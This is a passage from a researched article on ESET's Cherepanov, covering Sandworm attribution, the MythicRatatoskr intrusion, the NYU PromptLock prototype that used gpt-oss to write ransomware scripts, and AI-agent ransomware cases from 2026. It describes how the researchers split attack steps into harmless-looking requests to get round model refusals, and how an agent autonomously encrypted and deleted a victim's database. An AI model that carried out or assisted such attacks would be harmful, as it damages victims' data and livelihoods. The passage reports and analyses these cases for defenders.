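
### Naming a group and naming a state

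In the same article, ESET explained why it does not attribute attacks to states. It uses "group" to mean a set of attacks that share technical features such as code and control servers. It does not usually help identify the people who write or use the malware, so it has no direct knowledge of whom they work for. Companies can also group the same activity differently. Dragos' *ELECTRUM and KAMACITE* divides activity that overlaps with Sandworm's between two groups, one that gets into networks and one that attacks the physical equipment.

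Britain and the United States went further, publicly blaming the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. On 15 October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The indictment lists "Telebots" and "Sandworm Team" among researchers' names for the unit. It charges the officers with one conspiracy that included the BlackEnergy, Industroyer and NotPetya attacks, which ESET had linked.

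Many of its details about M.E.Doc match Cherepanov's, including the identification numbers and, to within a day, the dates of the three updates. The match is limited confirmation of his findings, because the prosecutors did not say where each detail came from and may have taken some from his analysis, which had been public for three years. But some of the allegations could not have come from malware analysis. The prosecutors alleged that three of the officers had studied M.E.Doc and the EDRPOU system from about April 2017, and that two of them celebrated after the attack. ESET had found a resemblance between NotPetya and the December 2016 version of KillDisk, and the prosecutors accused one officer of working on both, including KillDisk's drawing of a mask from the television series *Mr. Robot*.

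These remain accusations, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) notes that the defendants are innocent until proven guilty. The announcement is less exact than the indictment on one point, because it says KillDisk caused a blackout. It thanks Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter for their help but does not mention ESET.

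ESET (2026) still uses labels such as "China-aligned" and "Iran-aligned". For Sandworm, though, the company now repeats the attribution to Unit 74455.

### MythicRatatoskr and the grain company

Cherepanov has continued to follow Sandworm. The programme for his talk at the LABScon security conference, *Inside a Sandworm Attack* (Cherepanov, 2026), lists him as a principal malware researcher. According to the talk's abstract, ESET investigated more than ten incidents in 2025 involving destructive malware that it attributed to Sandworm, most of them in Ukraine.

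One of the victims was a Ukrainian grain logistics company. SecurityWeek reported ESET's view that attacks on the grain sector, Ukraine's main source of revenue, were probably an attempt to weaken its war economy. In ESET's *MythicRatatoskr* (2026), published on 22 October, Cherepanov and Strýček described how the attack unfolded:

- On 16 July 2025, a phishing email led to the installation of MATCHWOK, a backdoor belonging to UAC-0099, a group that ESET considers aligned with Russian interests.
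- The next morning, a backdoor that no one had documented before, MythicRatatoskr, arrived on the same machine. The attackers later put it on other computers in the company.
- On 17 September, someone wiped data across the network with SDelete, a legitimate tool for erasing files, which they distributed through Group Policy.

MythicRatatoskr's control server was inside Yggdrasil, an experimental network in which computers pass encrypted traffic to one another without a central operator. The victim's machines therefore didn't have to connect directly to an ordinary server.

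Cherepanov and Strýček concluded that UAC-0099 had broken in and then handed its access to Sandworm. There is good evidence that both groups were involved, since the intrusion began with UAC-0099's tools and ESET had seen Sandworm wipe networks this way many times. But anyone can use SDelete and Group Policy, so the case for Sandworm depends on ESET's experience of how the group combines them.

The middle is less certain. Cherepanov and Strýček had high confidence that MATCHWOK had delivered MythicRatatoskr, because the two appeared on the same machine about a day apart. But the wiping came two months later, and two groups can break into the same company without knowing about each other. A handover is still the more likely explanation, partly because ESET had already reported that UAC-0099 was passing targets to Sandworm. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian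 grain firm*, reported that ESET could not determine which of the two groups had mainly operated MythicRatatoskr. Cherepanov told her that ESET had not seen the backdoor anywhere else, so there is no other case to compare it with.

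## PromptLock: the announcement, the correction and his views on AI

### The sample and the announcement

On 25 August 2025, someone in the United States uploaded an unfamiliar program to VirusTotal. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* says Cherepanov found it that same day, while Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU's Work* (2025) says he found it on the morning of 26 August. ESET announced the find later on the 26th. *First of a kind Ransomware with an AI Engine discovered by researchers* (Griffin, 2025) reports Cherepanov's LinkedIn remark that the announcement came only 18 hours after the samples had turned up.

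PromptLock contained written instructions for a language model in place of the code that ordinary ransomware uses to steal or encrypt files. It sent them to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The model replied with short scripts in Lua, a small programming language that works on Windows, Linux and macOS, and PromptLock ran them. The scripts listed the victim's files, inspected their contents, copied some out and encrypted them. The model could write different code each time, even though the instructions never changed.

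ESET (2025) called PromptLock "the first known AI-powered ransomware" and listed seven files, four for Linux and three for Windows. In the same post, ESET said it had not seen the program used in any attack and thought the program was a proof of concept or unfinished work. The Bitcoin address for the ransom would have been an odd choice for a criminal, since it appears to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous creator.

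In a press release the next day, ESET (2025) still called PromptLock a proof of concept, but it also spoke of a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate and said twice that the threat was "very real".

### NYU comes forward

Six researchers at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, built the program to find out whether a language model could run a ransomware attack by itself. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the paper describing it, came out in the same week as ESET's announcement. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the paper's lead author, said that the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during its final tests, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. ESET had found it there without knowing where it came from.

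ESET updated its post on 3 September to say that the NYU researchers had contacted it. Accounts differ on when. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement, which would be 28 August. But Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) reported in early September that the researchers had made contact "this week" and had published their paper the week before. Security Boulevard is probably right, because its reporter was writing as events unfolded and the timing fits ESET's correction. If so, ESET learned the truth about a week after its announcement. NYU's two days may be the time between the announcement and the paper's publication.

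### Where ESET and NYU described the program differently

ESET said PromptLock used the model "locally", which suggests the model ran on the victim's computer. In NYU's experiments, the model ran on a separate computer with two powerful graphics processors, and the program contacted it over a network. The smaller of NYU's two models is a file of about 14 gigabytes, and none of the three victim computers in the tests had more than 8 gigabytes of memory.

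Cherepanov had understood this. He told CyberScoop that attackers would not have to install the model inside the victim's network, because they could connect from there to a server running it. Some press coverage missed this. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* announced that hackers had finally found a practical use for local AI models. The difference matters to defenders because they can look for and block a program's connections to a model running elsewhere, as Raz and colleagues recommended.

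The two accounts also differ on whether PromptLock could destroy data. ESET said in its post of 26 August that this function did not seem to exist yet, and in its press release a day later that it was in the code but inactive. In NYU's tests it worked in 95% of runs. ESET may have had an earlier version, or PromptLock's design may have caused the confusion. A "function" in PromptLock is mostly an instruction to the model, so an analyst who finds one has to work out whether the program ever sends it. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because the NYU paper describes the finished prototype, not the particular files on VirusTotal.

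### What the prototype could do

Raz and colleagues set up three victims: a Windows PC, a Linux company server, and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that stood in for an industrial controller. They hid ten sensitive files, such as a tax return or a list of passwords, among a few hundred ordinary ones on each machine. They then gave gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b ten runs on each machine. The model had to survey the system, pick out the sensitive files, decide what to do with them, write the code to do it and compose a ransom note.

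Both models selected theft for the PC, encryption for the server and destruction for the controller, except in one run where the smaller model selected both theft and encryption for the server's files.

| Victim and attack | Attack worked: larger model | Attack worked: smaller model | Extracted file contents: larger model | Extracted file contents: smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC, theft | 70% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
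| Server, encryption | 90% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Controller, destruction | 100% | 90% | 40% | 90% |

Encryption worked in 85% of runs and destruction in 95%, averaged over the two models. The paper's text gives 65% for theft, but the two figures in its table average 60%.

The larger model did badly at extracting file contents because it often refused on privacy grounds. Despite these refusals, the program went on to encrypt or delete files whose contents it had not seen, though the ransom note became less personal. The researchers relied on each request looking harmless to a model that could not see the rest of the plan. They did not use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules.

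The smaller model refused less but wrote worse code. On the server, its encryption code ran to completion in eight of ten runs, but it implemented the cipher correctly in only one of those eight. Raz and colleagues thought attackers could work around most of the mistakes when decrypting, but that some might leave files unrecoverable. ESET found the smaller model named in its samples. Those samples would therefore have been unreliable as criminal ransomware, and victims have little reason to pay a gang that may not be able to restore their files.

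The experiments also began with the program already on the victim's machine. It did not try to break in, gain extra privileges, evade security software or spread to other computers, whereas NotPetya had spread through whole companies by itself eight years earlier. The novelty was how little work an attack would take. The researchers put the cost of a complete run at about $0.70 with a paid commercial model and nearly nothing with an open-weight one. The program targeted only files that seemed valuable, so it caused none of the heavy disk activity that often exposes ransomware.

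### How well the announcement held up

ESET was right on the most important point, that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept, even though it had looked at the malware for less than a day and did not know who wrote it. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* later stated that ESET had at first mistaken PromptLock for an active threat, which is unfair to ESET's original post. CyberScoop had also described PromptLock as ransomware "in the wild", although the same article quoted ESET saying it probably wasn't.

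ESET's publicity did invite the misunderstanding, though. The headline of its press release dropped the word "known" and called PromptLock "the first AI-powered ransomware". As with the Stuxnet comparison in 2017, the boldest wording was in the promotional material. ESET also had little need to publish within 18 hours, because it had seen no attacks. It said on X that it had a responsibility to inform other defenders, but waiting a few days would have done them little harm, and by then NYU's paper was out.

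After the correction, iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* said the program was not a real attempt at criminal malware. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* cited a real criminal case instead. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic had reported that a criminal was using its programming assistant, Claude Code, to break into networks, steal data and work out how much ransom to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. The criminal had at least 17 victims, including hospitals and emergency services.

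ESET replied that its findings "remain valid" because the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is true only if "AI-powered" means that the ransomware uses a model during the attack. Raz and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models produced working ransomware, and an earlier demonstration called BlackMamba, which used a model to write the code of a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) while it was running. The NYU team believed it was the first to show something more specific, a model running the attack from start to finish.

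A harder objection is that readers of a security company's alert about "ransomware" will assume that criminals are behind it. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of harms from AI, classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident because no one had been harmed.

ESET's later statements are harder to defend than the original post. In its report on June to November 2025, ESET said that AI-powered malware "moved from theory to reality" with the discovery of PromptLock, according to Channel Post MEA's *ESET Threat Report Warns of Rising AI-Driven Attacks, NFC Threats*. ESET had known since early September that PromptLock was an academic experiment. Digital Watch's *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat*, drawing on ESET's report, said AI-driven malware was now an active threat and gave PromptLock as its example. The press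 release still had no correction in July 2026.

Raz was not upset. He told CyberScoop that uploading the program had been "a stroke of luck", since people started discussing defences, and that presenting it as a real threat had made the coverage much wider. The coverage was also good for his paper. His team is partly responsible for the confusion, because it put the program on VirusTotal with nothing to show ESET who had made it. The upload is also somewhat at odds with the paper's assurance that the team had released "no usable ransomware samples", although the program could do little without a model to connect to.

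### What Cherepanov has said about AI

Cherepanov made his strongest claims in the press release. He said AI had made sophisticated attacks "dramatically easier" and removed the need for teams of skilled developers, and that one well-configured model was now enough to create complex, self-adapting malware. PromptLock turned out to be poor evidence for this, because six researchers had built it and the model they named in ESET's samples usually got the encryption wrong. Cherepanov could not have known either fact at the time, but he also had no evidence that an unskilled person had made the program.

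He was more careful in an interview on ESET's website, saying that PromptLock showed some sophistication and novelty but that in its current form it "does not pose a serious threat". The press release had called the threat very real. The two statements are compatible if the interview was about this program and the press release was about what might follow it, but someone who read only the press release would have been more alarmed than Cherepanov seems to have been.

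He also changed his emphasis on detection. In the press release he warned that such malware, if properly implemented, could make defenders' work considerably harder. Speaking to CyberScoop, he added "theoretically" and explained that PromptLock's traces could differ from one run to the next. In the interview he pointed out that only the scripts vary, and that security software can recognise the program that requests them because it stays the same.

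This is a good answer to Raz and colleagues, who wrote that the constant variation would make traditional defences ineffective. Raz said that no major antivirus product had flagged the program when his team uploaded it, but this is common with new malware and usually lasts until someone like Cherepanov finds a sample and writes a rule for it. Attackers can respond by altering the main program between attacks, as they already do with ordinary malware.

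Cherepanov made one firm forecast in the interview, that it was "almost certain" criminals would use AI to create new ransomware families. He expected ransomware to become more sophisticated, spread faster and be harder to detect, and to threaten individuals and small businesses as well as large organisations. The forecast was fairly safe, since the criminal in Anthropic's report had already used Claude Code to write malware.

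### Criminals and AI in 2026

The best test of his forecast so far came in July 2026. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) of the cloud security firm Sysdig reported what the company considers the first ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent broke into a server, found its way to a company's production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When one of its logins failed, it worked out the cause and sent a fix in 31 seconds, which Sysdig thought was too fast for a person. The agent's code was also full of comments explaining its choices, which people rarely write in commands they will use once.

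Clark later explained that a person had still chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and obtained the first credentials, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. That person seems to have been unskilled at extortion. The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which the model may have reproduced from memory, though it also belongs to an active wallet. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quoted Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who compared the operator to an amateur and objected to reports that discussed only the AI.

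JADEPUFFER supports Cherepanov's claim that attackers no longer need a skilled team, at least against a badly protected target, but it also shows what can go wrong without one. VoidLink, a Linux malware framework that Check Point Research (2026) exposed in January 2026, suggests that skill still matters a lot, even if AI may have replaced the rest of the team. Its developer used AI to produce work that looked like a professional team's, but also had deep knowledge of security and a disciplined way of working.

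A more ordinary example came in November 2026 from 3AM, an established criminal ransomware operation. *3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu of the security company Bitdefender, described an attack on schools in Britain by a 3AM affiliate. Some of it looked like the work of a person and some like that of an AI agent. After a command failed, the next attempt came within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten all of it. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu inferred that a person was choosing the tasks and a model was handling the retries. He could not examine the attacker's computer, so he could not rule out that someone was copying text between a chatbot and the victim's network.

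Neither attack involved the kind of new ransomware family that Cherepanov had predicted. JADEPUFFER's agent used the database's own encryption function, and 3AM already existed. The closest successor to PromptLock's design may be PromptSpy, which ESET (2026) describes as the first known Android malware to use generative AI while running. It uses Google's Gemini model to interpret the phone's screen. It isn't ransomware, and it depends on a commercial model, not an open-weight one. According to Walton in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), hackers still tended to prefer Claude and ChatGPT because open models took more expertise and computing power to run. Axios also reported that open models were catching up in hacking ability, so the smaller model's poor results in NYU's tests probably understate what current open models can do.

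Broader surveys from 2026 describe a gradual change in how criminals use AI. Recorded Future (2026) found that in the first half of the year, criminals mostly used it to improve their existing malware and methods, not to run fully autonomous attacks. Rapid7 (2026) reached a similar conclusion and listed uses such as writing phishing emails, debugging code and sorting through stolen data. Both companies sell security products and had reason to describe a more serious threat, so their restrained findings are more convincing.

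Academic researchers were more sceptical still. The University of Edinburgh (2026) announced a peer-reviewed study that found the most pressing risks probably came from legitimate companies adopting poorly secured AI agents and software, rather than from criminals adopting AI. JADEPUFFER came later but fits the study's finding in one respect, because the agent got in through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, which the victim had left open to the internet with a known flaw.

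Early cases give mixed support to Cherepanov's expectation that ransomware would become harder to detect. NYU's prototype left few of the usual signs, but researchers told Axios that many real AI-assisted attacks still exposed the attackers' servers or left prompts in the malware. Clark recommended that defenders look for the explanatory comments that JADEPUFFER's agent had written into its code.
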